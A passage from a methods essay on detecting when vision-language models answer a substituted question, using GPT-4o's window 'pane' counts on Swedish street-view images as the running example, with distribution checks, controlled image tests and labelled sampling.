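A rough calculation shows how much a separate check might help. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 street photographs show the layers, and the closed models' rates from VAD-R apply. Answering directly, a model would give a number for 98 of the 100 usable photographs and 753 of the 900 others. With a separate check, it would accept 68 usable photographs and 46 unusable ones. The share of numbers without visible support would fall from 88% to 40%, but the analyst would lose almost a third of the usable photographs. The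 true rates for windows could be very different.

Letting the model abstain doesn't help when it has substituted a question that has a clear answer. If a model takes "panes" to mean subdivisions and clearly sees six areas of glass, 6 might have a 0.95 probability of being the right answer to that question. Even with a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, the model would do better to answer, because the threshold is only 0.75. Asking the model separately "Can you see how many panes there are?" would also get a yes, because it would interpret "panes" the same way.

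Methods based on uncertainty have the same weakness. They did poorly even on MM-AQA's exam questions, where the problem was missing evidence rather than a double meaning. Treating Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest confidence rating as an abstention caught only 14 of the 253 unanswerable questions. Sampling ten replies and abstaining when no answer had a majority caught 17.3%. If a window has six clear subdivisions, the model might well answer 6 all ten times, so this method would not abstain.

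## Finding a substituted question in the answers alone

A single confident answer of 6 may look unremarkable, but an analyst can detect a substituted question from thousands of answers, because the numbers of layers and subdivisions are distributed differently. This requires no labelled images. The analyst writes down what the answers should look like if the model answered the intended question, does the same for each plausible substitute, and compares each set of expectations with the actual answers.

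It is best to write the expectations down before looking at the data, because afterwards one can easily invent an explanation for almost any pattern. It is too late to do this for the Swedish window counts, since Johansson and colleagues named the substituted question when they published the numbers, but the counts are still a good example to practise on.

| Feature of the answers | If the model counted layers | If it counted subdivisions |
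|---|---|---|
| Highest values | 3, occasionally 4 | 6, 8, 12 or more |
| Answers of 3 | Common in Sweden | Some |
| Answers of 5 and 7 | None | Few, because bars usually form a regular grid |
| Oldest buildings | The same as newer ones, or lower | Higher |

### The published counts

The table below condenses the counts that Johansson and colleagues published. It gives the percentage of heated floor area for which GPT-4o returned each number.

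| Group of buildings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National protection | 0.03 | 13.95 | 20.24 | 0.00 | 17.00 | 45.31 | 3.45 |
| Local protection (Räkna Q) | 0.06 | 26.12 | 32.94 | 0.11 | 13.19 | 25.56 | 1.97 |
| Old buildings | 0.08 | 10.69 | 42.40 | 0.09 | 15.41 | 29.80 | 1.48 |
| Added by heritage score | 0.00 | 22.71 | 24.37 | 0.42 | 14.97 | 35.99 | 1.52 |
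| No assigned heritage value | 0.28 | 58.91 | 36.21 | 0.14 | 2.95 | 1.46 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.25 | 53.58 | 36.29 | 0.14 | 4.42 | 5.04 | 0.25 |

These percentages are shares of floor area, so GPT-4o answered 6 for 45% of the floor area in nationally protected buildings, but not necessarily for 45% of those buildings. The 154,710 energy certificates cover 346 million square metres, an average of about 2,240 each, and larger buildings count for more. In the locally protected group, for example, answers of 20 account for 0.27% of the area, or about 20,500 square metres, which could be nine average certificates or one very large one.

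### Too many sixes

Windows with four layers exist. *Energi i bebyggelsen* (Mattsson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2010) reports that ELIB, a Swedish housing survey from 1991–92, had a category for windows with three or four sheets of glass. Six layers are not plausible in an ordinary building, yet answers of 6 or more account for 5.3% of all floor area and 49% of the floor area in nationally protected buildings.

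The answers of 4 are also suspicious, because they cover about 32 times as much floor area as the answers of 3, and four-layer windows can't be 32 times as common as triple glazing.

The numbers also fit a count of subdivisions. The values above 4 in the full table are 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 20, and a grid with at least two rows and two columns can produce every one of them. The table has no 5s, 7s or 11s, which would need all the areas of glass to be in a single row or column. Simply being bad at counting layers would not explain why 5 and 7 are missing. GPT-4o does give those numbers when counting floors, reporting five for 9,975 certificates and seven for 1,324.

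This is good evidence about which question the answers fit, but not about how the model reached them. If old Swedish windows typically have six areas of glass, GPT-4o could have answered 6 because the façade looked old, without counting any bars.

### Too few threes

Sweden should have plenty of triple glazing, because a building code that took effect in 1976, after the first oil crisis, effectively required it. *A breakthrough for coated glazing in Sweden* (Bülow-Hübe, 2002) describes triple-pane windows as standard in new homes and non-residential buildings from the end of the 1970s.

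In the street-view data, 29,539 certificates (19%) are for buildings from the 1980s and 1990s. But GPT-4o answered 3 for only 0.14% of the floor area, about 485,000 square metres. If all those buildings had triple glazing and the model had recognised it, their average floor area would have to be 16 square metres.

Official figures on the national share of triple glazing are less direct. The ELIB survey recorded the number of sheets of glass, but it grouped one with two and three with four. Boverket's later survey of the building stock recorded U-values instead, as *Teknisk status i den svenska bebyggelsen* (Hjortsberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2010) explains. A U-value is the heat in watts that passes through one square metre for each degree of temperature difference, so a lower value means better insulation.

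The U-values still allow a rough estimate. To compare the two surveys, Mattsson and colleagues assumed a U-value of 2.6 for windows with one or two sheets and 1.9 for windows with three or four. If x is the share with three or four sheets, the average is

2.6(1 − x) + 1.9x.

Hjortsberg and colleagues report averages of just over 2.1 for blocks of flats and just under 2.3 for non-residential buildings, which give x ≈ 0.7 and x ≈ 0.4. Replacing 2.6 with 2.4 lowers these to about 0.6 and 0.2. A heat-reflecting coating lowers the U-value without adding a sheet, so the estimates may be too high. However, Bülow-Hübe notes that few Swedish windows had such coatings by 2002. Even a tenth of the lowest estimate would be 2%, which is 14 times the share for which GPT-4o answered 3.

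The missing 3s therefore show that the answers are a poor measure of layers. But a model that counted layers and failed to detect the third sheet would also answer 1 or 2, so the missing 3s don't show that the model counted subdivisions instead. The shortage is slightly odd under either reading, since a window can easily have three areas of glass side by side. GPT-4o reported three floors for 37,086 certificates, so a general tendency to avoid answering 3 doesn't explain it.

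### Higher numbers in older buildings

Answers of 4 or more cover 65.8% of the floor area in nationally protected buildings, built on average in 1841, and 40.7% in locally protected buildings, built on average in 1921. They cover 46.7% in the group that qualified by age and only 4.5% in buildings with no assigned heritage value.

If the answers were counts of window layers, the oldest buildings should have the same number as newer ones or slightly fewer. New buildings began to have a third layer in the 1970s, but many old buildings have had their windows replaced since. Mattsson and colleagues found almost identical average U-values for detached houses from before 1961 and houses from 1961–75, and give window replacement as one reason. Hjortsberg and colleagues also found only a modest improvement in newer buildings.

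The trend in the GPT-4o answers is therefore the opposite of what was expected. The expected relation is weak, so a small difference between the groups would have meant little, but the rise was from 4.5% to 65.8%. The number of glazing layers would not explain a rise that large. Glazing bars could, since old windows often have them.

The buildings "added by heritage score" are weaker evidence than the other groups because their scores came from the same GPT-4o replies as the pane counts. Their many 6s might partly reflect the model's idea of what a historic building looks like. The groups taken from registers provide more independent evidence.

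### What an answer of 1 can mean

On its own, an answer of 1 could mean single glazing, a window without bars, or missing evidence. The full set of answers contains too many 1s for most of them to mean single glazing.

Single-glazed windows in German buildings have an average U-value of 4.7, according to the window industry association VFF (2024). If 53.58% of Swedish windows were single-glazed, they alone would add 0.5358 × 4.7 ≈ 2.5 to the national average. That is more than the surveyed averages of 2.1 to 2.3, even if no heat escaped through the other windows.

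The same figures give an upper limit. Suppose every other window had modern coated triple glazing, which has a U-value of 1.1 in VFF's figures. The share of single glazing could then be at most

(2.3 − 1.1)/(4.7 − 1.1) ≈ 33%.

With a more realistic 1.9 for the other windows, the limit falls to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from different countries and years, Boverket's survey left out schools, and a share of floor area is not a share of windows. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 to 40 percentage points, so a large part of the 1s cannot be correct counts of layers.

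This also counts against another possible substitute question, how many separate sheets of glass the window has. The answer is 12 for a double-glazed window with six subdivisions, and a correct answer of 1 would again require single glazing.

The answers of 2 are less informative. Double glazing and windows with two areas of glass side by side are both common, so a 36.29% share would not be surprising under either reading.

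GPT-4o seems hardly ever to have abstained. The pane counts cover 346.25 million square metres, exactly the area that also has heritage scores, so no building dropped out because GPT-4o declined to count. The only possible abstentions are the 0s, which fall outside the permitted range and cover 0.25% of the area, but these might instead mean that the façade had no visible windows. Many of the photographs must have shown no usable trace of a second sheet of glass, so the lack of abstentions alone should have worried an analyst who wanted to count layers.

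### Why 9.7% is not the rate of substitution

Answers of 4 or more cover 9.7% of the floor area, but the model may have answered the wrong question for a larger share. A model that counted subdivisions for every building in Sweden would also give many 1s and 2s, because many windows have no bars or only one.

Let s be the share of floor area for which the answers follow subdivisions, and let b be the share of that area where the answer is 6. Since a count of layers almost never gives 6,

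s × b ≈ 5.04%.

The published table gives only the product of b and s, which is 5.04%. If b is 20%, s is about 25%. If b is 10%, s is about 50%, and if b is 5.04%, s is 100%, meaning the model answered the substituted question everywhere. The table is therefore compatible with anything from a modest rate of substitution to a complete one. Finding b would require images for which people have recorded the number of subdivisions and which question each answer fits.

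Nor does the table show what caused the substitution, since it doesn't break the answers down by camera distance or image detail.

### Five checks for other data

The same reasoning works for other quantities, but each check can raise a false alarm or miss a real substitution.

| Check | Warning sign | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible range | Values that the intended quantity can't have | A genuine extreme, such as the 54 floors of Turning Torso | A substitute with the same range |
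| Missing values | No abstentions, or very many answers at the lowest permitted value | Clear images, or a low value that really is common | Guesses at a plausible middle value |
| Clustering | Numbers that are far too common or too rare | Rounding or rough estimation | Two quantities that favour the same numbers |
| Relations with known variables | The wrong direction, or an implausible strength | An unrecorded change, such as new windows in an old house | Two quantities that both rise with the known variable |
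| Drift between pilot and full data | A shift in the distribution | A different mix of cases | A pilot with the same fault |

Clustering probably raises the most false alarms. GPT-4o could give any heritage score from 1 to 100, but the published table lists only 15 values, nearly all multiples of 5. It dated 72 buildings to the 1910s, where the register has 2,600, and 43,229 to the 1950s, where the register has 18,716. These are signs of rough estimation, and there is no reason to think the model substituted another quantity for construction year. Clustering is better evidence of substitution when the substituted question would explain the particular numbers that recur, as a grid of bars would explain 4, 6 and 8.

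For relations with known variables, the choice of statistic matters. Dabrock and colleagues measured how strongly the categorical features in GPT's replies were associated with expert heritage classes, using Cramér's V:

V = √[(χ²/n) / min(k − 1, r − 1)].

Here χ² measures how far a table of counts departs from the counts expected if the two variables were unrelated, n is the number of cases, and k and r are the numbers of columns and rows. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

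The published pane counts allow a similar calculation, using floor area instead of the number of cases. Comparing the three register-based heritage groups with the buildings that have no assigned heritage value, and answers of 4 or more with lower ones, gives V ≈ 0.46. This association is strong enough to make the field useful for predicting heritage value, but it doesn't show that the field measures layers of glass. V has no sign, so it can't show that the relation runs in the wrong direction for layers. The substitution may even have made the field a better predictor of heritage value, because glazing bars are part of an old building's character.

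An implausibly strong relation is also a warning sign. A check for weak agreement alone would have missed GPT's near-perfect construction years, which it probably copied from the prompt.

A pilot's answers can differ from those in the full run because the mix of cases is different. In the Swedish data, 19% of the certificates in Stockholm are for buildings from before 1920, compared with 7% elsewhere. A pilot in Stockholm should therefore produce more 6s than the full run, even if the model counts subdivisions in both. The analyst can avoid mistaking this difference for a change in the question the model answers by comparing buildings of the same age and type. Sending some of the pilot images twice also helps, since Dabrock and colleagues found that GPT's answers to the same question varied.

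The age difference also matters for interpreting the early tests. If the test images were typical of Stockholm, they probably had a higher proportion of windows with glazing bars than the full set. That makes it somewhat less likely that the model was counting subdivisions all along and nobody had a chance to notice. This is weak evidence, however, because Johansson and colleagues don't describe the test images.

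### Substitutes with the expected distribution

All five checks can fail together. Suppose that in some town 20% of windows have one layer, 60% have two and 20% have three, and that the numbers of subdivisions happen to have the same distribution but are unrelated to the layers. A model that counts subdivisions perfectly then produces exactly the distribution the analyst expects. Its answer matches the number of layers for

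0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44%

of the windows and is wrong for the other 56%. The range and the clustering look right. A relation with building age could expose the problem, but only if layers and subdivisions change with age in different ways.

Answers from prior knowledge are even harder to detect. If a model guesses the number of glazing layers from a building's apparent age, its answers will fall in a sensible range and may well have the right relation to construction year. They might vary too little among buildings of the same age, because some of those buildings have had their windows replaced. But to notice this, the analyst needs to know how much variation to expect, and the Swedish surveys' average U-values don't show that for glazing layers.

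## Testing with controlled changes to the image and the question

An experiment can show that a model is answering a different question even when the distribution of its answers looks right. The analyst keeps the object the same, changes one thing about the image or the prompt, and checks whether the answers change as they should if the model is answering the intended question.

In the study by Dabrock and colleagues, GPT-4o apparently copied construction years from the prompt, and this would be an easy case to test first. An analyst could send the same photograph twice, with 1890 in one prompt and 1960 in the other. An estimate based on the picture should stay about the same. If the answer changes from 1890 to 1960, the responses fit the question "which year is in the prompt?" If the answer moves only part of the way, the model probably used both the picture and the prompt.

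### A two-by-two test for windows

For windows, the analyst needs to vary the number of glass layers and the number of subdivisions independently. The smallest design uses four windows, two with double glazing and two with triple glazing. One window of each type has four subdivisions and the other has six. Everything else stays the same, including the prompt, the light and the camera position.

The table shows the answers expected from a model that is answering each question. The layer effect is the average answer for the triple-glazed windows minus the average for the double-glazed ones. The subdivision effect is the average for six subdivisions minus the average for four.

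| Question the answers follow | 2 layers, 4 subdivisions | 2 layers, 6 subdivisions | 3 layers, 4 subdivisions | 3 layers, 6 subdivisions | Layer effect | Subdivision effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many layers? | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| How many subdivisions? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| How many separate sheets of glass? | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| How many layers do windows usually have? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

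The windows have four or six subdivisions so that nobody can mistake a correct count of subdivisions for a count of layers.

The test can also estimate how often the model switches. If a share s of the answers follow subdivisions and the rest follow layers, the layer effect is 1 − s and the subdivision effect is 2s. Effects of 0.75 and 0.5 would suggest that a quarter of the answers follow subdivisions. The estimate assumes that the model switches equally often for all four windows, and it applies only to photographs like those in the test.

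Four photographs are too few, because one odd reflection could change the result. The analyst should use many windows of each kind and send each photograph more than once. Removable glazing bars let the analyst change the subdivisions without changing the window. Changing the layers is harder and usually means photographing different windows or using computer-generated ones.

The layers also have to be visible. If the photograph shows no trace of the third sheet, the layer effect will be zero even if the model interprets the question correctly. Someone who hasn't been told the answer should first try to count the layers from the photograph alone.

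Repeating the test with a different prompt shows whether the wording matters. If the subdivision effect is 2 when the prompt asks for "panes" and 0 when it defines glazing layers, the wording caused the substitution. If the effect is still 2 with the definition, the analyst needs to look for another cause.

### A scale series

The analyst can test whether low image resolution causes the switch by shrinking close photographs of windows in stages and sending every version with the same prompt. Someone must have counted the layers of each window on site. The analyst then classifies each reply as correct, substituted (the number of subdivisions), some other number, or an abstention.

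The table shows invented results for two models, each tested on 100 double-glazed windows with six subdivisions.

| Width of window in pixels | A: correct | A: substituted | A: other | A: abstained | B: correct | B: substituted | B: other | B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 80 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 85 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 55 | 3 | 32 | 10 | 20 | 75 | 3 | 2 |
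| 50 | 35 | 3 | 42 | 20 | 5 | 88 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 20 | 2 | 48 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 20 |

Both models become less accurate as the windows shrink. Model A simply makes more errors, while model B starts answering a different question somewhere between 200 and 100 pixels. At 25 pixels, model B also begins to fail to detect the bars, so it answers that other question less often.

Totals like these can hide sudden changes. If the answer switches abruptly for every window but at a different size for each, the overall share of substituted answers still rises smoothly. The analyst should therefore also read the replies for each window in order of size. The series 2, 2, 6, 6, 6 suggests a change of question, whereas 2, 3, 2, 1, 3 looks more like growing error.

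The series should include single- and triple-glazed windows, because a model that always answers 2 from prior knowledge would get every double-glazed window right at every size. A correct answer from a picture too coarse to show the layers is a warning sign that the model may be relying on prior knowledge.

Shrinking a picture removes detail and usually reduces the number of visual tokens. To separate these effects, the analyst can also test the model on a copy of each shrunken picture enlarged to its original dimensions. Enlarging restores the number of tokens but not the lost detail.

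Testing a change at several strengths makes it easier to tell a real effect from random variation in a model's replies, because only a real effect should grow with the strength of the change. Tan (2026) used this reasoning in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, adding artificial fog, blur and other defects to 150 street photographs. When Tan increased the fog from roughly its real-life strength to about twice that, the shift in the model's scores grew for all twelve qualities it rated.

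A shrunken close-up differs from a distant photograph. From farther away, the glass reflects different objects, and trees or cars are more likely to block the view. If the scale series shows a switch, the analyst should also check real distant photographs.

### Several street views of one building

The Swedish study seems to allow a natural version of this test, because Johansson and colleagues had about 1.5 images per building on average. If the model answered 2 for a near view of a building and 6 for a distant view of the same building, distance might explain the difference.

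The two views usually show different walls, because the program kept only the shortest sightline for each wall. The street front may have windows with glazing bars while the side has plain ones. A model that counted subdivisions correctly in both pictures would then give different answers even if distance had no effect.

The longer sightlines that the program discarded would make better pairs, because they could show the same wall from a second distance. Older Street View images of the wall might also help. But the date, season, light, traffic, viewing angle and camera could still differ, and the owner might have replaced the windows between the two photos.

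Pairs taken from similar distances can show how much these other differences between photographs matter. Suppose that in 100 near-and-far pairs, 30 answers switch from layers to subdivisions as the camera moves away, and 5 switch the other way. In 100 pairs taken from similar distances, 5 switch in each direction. The other differences explain about 5 of the 30 switches, and the remaining 25 are probably due to distance or something that changes with it, such as the amount of detail.

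### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Tan's main experiment shows why such a baseline is necessary. It used CityPulse, a collection of Google Street View images from five US cities in which people had marked substantial redevelopment. Tan selected 4,648 pairs of photographs from the 435 positions where they had marked none. Each pair showed an apparently unchanged street on consecutive visits, with the same direction, field of view and image size. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each photograph from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, such as how safe, wealthy or green the street looked.

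| What changed | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same image and prompt again | 0.01 |
| The image's compression, with no visible difference | 0.52 |
| The order of the twelve questions | 0.53 |
| A new photograph of the same unchanged street | 0.80 |
| A different place in the same city | 1.19 |

(Tan measured the first three differences on 40 images from another collection.)

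Using a second photograph of the same street changed the score two-thirds as much as using a different place in the city. When the score was for how lively the street looked, the second photograph changed it more than the different place did.

The near-perfect consistency of repeated requests didn't last either. In a second batch two months later, identical requests gave scores 0.24 points apart on average, and scores from the two batches differed by 0.58 points. An analyst who tests one prompt in September and another in November could mistake a change in the service for an effect of the wording, so it is safer to run all versions of a test at the same time.

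About half of the variance between repeated photographs came from the scoring, and averaging over different question orders could remove it. Averaging over four orders reduced the average difference from 0.84 to 0.67 points in the second batch. The other half depended on the photographs. Tan tried to predict it from six measurements of each image, including contrast, brightness and sharpness, but they explained almost none of it.

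Window counts may well be more stable than ratings of liveliness, since a window has a definite number of subdivisions. Tan's figures therefore can't serve as an error rate for the Swedish counts. But they do show that one changed answer from one pair of photographs is weak evidence.

Differences between cameras can also cause false alarms. Tan made two pictures from each of 40 panoramas, simulating a narrow-angle camera in one and a wide-angle camera pointing four degrees to the side in the other. Both pictures showed the same place at the same moment, yet the model reported a physical change in 23 of the 40 pairs. When Tan converted the pictures to nearly the same field of view, the model reported a change in only 2. Paired views of windows should likewise show the same area of wall wherever possible.

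### Changing the question and the view separately

If an analyst rewrites a prompt and adds a better photograph at the same time, an improvement could come from either change. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa separated the two in an experiment on roofs. They first asked a general question about the building with a street photograph. Next they kept the photograph but asked only about the roof. Finally they kept the roof question and added an aerial photograph, changing only the opening sentences that described the pictures.

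They measured the results with macro-F1, which starts with a separate score for each class, such as tile or metal:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For tile roofs, TP is the number of tile roofs the model labels as tile, FP is the number of other roofs it labels as tile, and FN is the number of tile roofs it does not label as tile. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare material counts as much as a common one. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa included only classes with at least five examples in the average.

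| Test | Model | General question, street photo | Roof question, street photo | Roof question, street and aerial photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material of 81 roofs in the OpenFACADES cities | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42% | 56% | 81% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 52% | 65% |
| Shape of 128 roofs in the OpenFACADES cities | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 45% | 40% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| Material of 139 roofs in Florida | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | 50% | 54% |
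| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 44% | 52% |

(OpenFACADES is a collection of building images from seven cities in Europe, the United States and the Philippines.)

On the 81 roofs, Claude's macro-F1 for material rose from 41.7% to 55.7% with the new question, and then to 80.9% with the aerial photograph. The new question added 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 4.4 to 24.0), and the photograph added 25.5 (13.9 to 37.0). For Gemini, the new question added 19.1 points and the photograph added 13.2. The interval for Gemini's gain from the photograph was −0.5 to 27.1, which includes zero, so the evidence that the photograph helped Gemini is weaker.

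The new question also improved Claude's score for roof shape, by 8.3 points (2.6 to 14.3), but the aerial photograph had no clear effect on shape. In Florida, the photograph had no clear effect on Claude's score for material either, possibly because the roof of a one-storey house is often easy to see from the street.

Even the gain from changing the question has several possible causes. The roof question covered fewer things and defined the categories, but it also removed the "not visible" option. Because "not visible" answers had counted as wrong, some of the 14-point gain may come from lucky guesses.

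The experiment measures sensitivity to wording and view, not task substitution. If a model says a tile roof is metal, its answer is wrong but still about roof material. To test for substitution, Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa would have needed to compare the wrong answers with a specific alternative, such as the most common roof material in each city.

The design would work well for windows if it also tested the old prompt with the new photograph. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa did not combine the general question with the aerial photograph, so they could not tell whether the photograph would have helped as much with that wording. An analyst testing windows could try the old and new prompts, each with and without a close photograph taken from an angle. If the answer changes from 6 to 2 only when the new prompt and the close photograph are used together, both the wording and the missing detail contributed.

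### Asking the model what it counted

Asking the model to explain how it interprets the question takes much less work. Before the full run, the analyst could send a few photographs with the instruction "State what you are going to count, without using the word 'pane', and then count it." A reply such as "I will count the areas of glass between the bars" would expose the ambiguity at once.

A correct restatement is weaker evidence, because the model might write that it will count sheets of glass lying one behind another and then guess 2. The restatement could also change the answer that follows it, so a pilot with restatements might go well while the full run, without them, produces counts of subdivisions. If the restatement helps, it should stay in the final prompt.

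The text a model has already written can outweigh the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They inserted a false sentence at the start of this reasoning, such as one giving the wrong colour for a cap in the picture. The image remained available, and they counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

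On questions about everyday scenes, the models answered correctly despite the false sentence 49.8% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 84%. A neutral sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94%, so the interruption itself did little harm. When a written description replaced the image, the models answered correctly despite the false sentence 86% of the time. When they were given the image, they did worse if the false sentence began "Looking at the image".

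Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" helped all ten models on everyday scenes, but only by 2 to 15 percentage points. This prompt sometimes made answers worse when the inserted sentence was true. On charts, one model then correctly answered only 78% of the questions it had previously gotten right.

Lyu and colleagues planted the false sentences and asked about colours, materials and states in everyday scenes, so their figures may not apply to a model's own counting mistakes. But the figures give a reason to doubt a model's check of its own answer in the same conversation. A model that has written "this window has 6 panes" may just justify that number when asked to check it.

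The analyst could instead ask the model to name its evidence and have a second model check it, but a plausible explanation can mislead the second model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this with 14 models acting as judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The researchers then added an explanation and kept everything else the same.

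| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer with a short explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone does not show most of the change. Explanations with no details about the picture did not have this effect. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

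Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer made judges less likely to reject wrong answers. In a separate test by Cai and colleagues with 12 judges, the box lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers with a short explanation from 57.5% to 50.3%. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but not reliably. With persuasive explanations, it raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for one model and lowered it by 1.0 for another.

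A substituted answer about windows may be even harder for a judge to reject, because its explanation can be true. For example, "There are 6 panes because the bars form three rows of two" may accurately describe the picture. A person who wants to know about insulation would see that this doesn't answer their question, but a second model given the same ambiguous prompt has no basis for rejecting it.

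Asking a contrasting question is more promising, because it doesn't rely on the model's account of what it did. It also doesn't require anyone to label the photographs. The analyst sends the same photographs in three separate sets of requests, one with the original prompt, one that clearly asks for subdivisions and one that clearly asks for layers. Suppose that on 100 photographs where the subdivision and layer answers differ, the original answer matches the subdivision answer 92 times and the layer answer 5 times. The original prompt is then very probably producing counts of subdivisions.

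Each question needs to be asked in a separate request so that one answer can't influence another. The result also depends on the model answering the two clear questions as asked. If its answers about layers rise with its answers about subdivisions from window to window, it may be substituting subdivisions for layers even when the prompt defines layers.

### Agreement between two models

Another common check is to send every image to two models and review the cases where they disagree. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa found some support for this. Claude and Gemini disagreed on 3% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute and region, and Claude was right more often when they agreed than when they disagreed.

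| Test | Cases where they disagreed | Claude right when they agreed | Claude right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls, UK | 3% | 97% | 62% |
| Roof material, Florida | 11% | 85% | 40% |
| Roof shape, OpenFACADES cities | 25% | 71% | 16% |

Someone who reviewed only the roofs on which the models disagreed would miss about two-thirds of Claude's errors on roof material in Florida. The models agreed on 89% of the roofs, and Claude was wrong on 15% of those, or about 13% of all roofs. Its errors where the models disagreed made up only about 7% of all roofs. For roof shape, the reviewer would miss about half of Claude's errors.

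When Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa took the most common answer from ten models, it scored lower than Claude alone in all 11 comparisons, by 0.8 to 20.1 percentage points. Five of the ten votes came from related Gemma models, so the votes were not all independent.

Agreement between models is especially weak evidence against task substitution. The word "panes" and a photograph with six clear areas of glass can lead two models to answer 6 for the same reason. Both have probably learned from similar text that "pane" can mean a subdivision and that double glazing is common. If each counts subdivisions correctly for 95% of windows and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on at least 90% of windows, even if neither has counted the layers of glazing.

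A disagreement between models can still be useful, particularly when one answers 2 and the other 6. The analyst should then check the prompt as well as the photograph, because both answers may be correct under different readings of the prompt.

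## Checking a labelled sample and judging the effect on the analysis

The two-by-two test can show that a model switches questions, but not how often it did so in the thousands of images an analyst wants to use. To estimate that, people have to record the right answers for a random sample of those images and compare them with the model's.

### Three labels for each image

The analyst first has to decide what counts as the right answer. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, define it as the result of the procedure a researcher would use on every item if time and money were no constraint. They write about text, where the procedure is usually careful reading by an expert. For glazing layers, it is inspecting the window in person with a flashlight. Having a person label the same distant photograph isn't good enough, because someone who can't see the second sheet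 of glass has to guess too.

Each building in the sample needs three labels:

- the number of glazing layers, counted on site
- the number of subdivisions, counted on site or in a sharp photograph
- the number of layers a person can make out in the photograph that the model received, or "undeterminable"

Someone who doesn't know the site count should supply the third label. If that label is "undeterminable", the model should have abstained. The labellers shouldn't see the model's answers either, since Johansson and colleagues warn that an automated assessment can influence the people who check it.

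By the time of a site visit, the owner may have replaced the windows shown in the photograph, so the labeller should ask, or compare the frames with the picture. Some buildings will be inaccessible. The analyst should record these as unknown rather than swap them for easier ones, because buildings that are easy to reach may also be close to the road. The analyst can then work out how much the unknown buildings could matter. If 180 of 200 buildings have an average of 2.0 layers and the other 20 are unknown, the average for all 200 lies between 1.9 and 2.2, assuming that every window has one to four layers.

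### Comparing the answers with both labels

The table shows invented results for 100 close and 100 distant images.

| The model's answer | Close images | Distant images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches both labels, which are equal | 28 | 27 |
| Matches the layers only | 62 | 6 |
| Matches the subdivisions only | 2 | 56 |
| Matches neither | 6 | 9 |
| Abstention | 2 | 2 |

An analyst who had recorded only the layers would find 123 of the 200 answers correct, or about 62%, and might conclude that the model is just poor at counting glass. The second label shows that the answers for distant images often match the subdivisions instead. Among the distant images, 62 answers match exactly one label, and 56 of those match the subdivisions. Among the close images, 64 answers match exactly one label, and only 2 of those match the subdivisions.

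The 55 answers that match both labels give no evidence of which question the model answered. The 6 distant answers that match only the layers are weak evidence that the model counted correctly. If the third label for those images is "undeterminable" and all 6 answers are 2, the model may have given the usual number without counting.

### Why a pilot can miss the switch

Suppose an analyst tests a prompt on 60 close images and finds no substitution. If the true rate among close images is p, the chance of finding no cases in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

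(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 images it gives 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%.

This limit applies only to close images. If half the images in the full set are distant and the model counts subdivisions in 80% of those, the overall error rate is at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, even if the model never makes this error on a close image. Enlarging the pilot to 6,000 close images would lower the limit for close images to 0.05%, but the overall rate would still be at least 40%.

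Checking two randomly chosen distant images would have been more useful than all the extra work. The chance that at least one of them shows the substitution is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Detecting rarer errors takes more images, but not very many. An analyst who checks 29 randomly chosen images has a 95% chance of catching at least one case of an error that affects 10% of images.

The analyst should therefore sort the full set by scale and draw a random sample from each band. If a program adjusts the zoom, as in Sweden, the bands should be based on the finest real detail as well as the camera distance. The overall rate is the average of the bands' rates, weighted by each band's share of the full set.

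| Detail in the image | Share of full set | Images labelled | Answers that followed subdivisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 60% | 50 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| Coarse | 10% | 50 | 40 |

The weighted rate is 0.6 × 0% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. Dividing 55 by 150 would give 37%, which is too high because coarse images make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

Labelling mainly the suspicious answers, such as the 6s, can confirm a suspicion quickly, but it misses windows with three subdivisions that the model has recorded as triple-glazed. Such a sample can't supply an error rate for the whole set, and neither could the Swedish experts' review, which concentrated on buildings near the cut-off for heritage value.

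### The effect on averages and energy estimates

If ordinary counting errors cancel out, the average answer is

average of q + s × (average of q′ − q over the substituted images),

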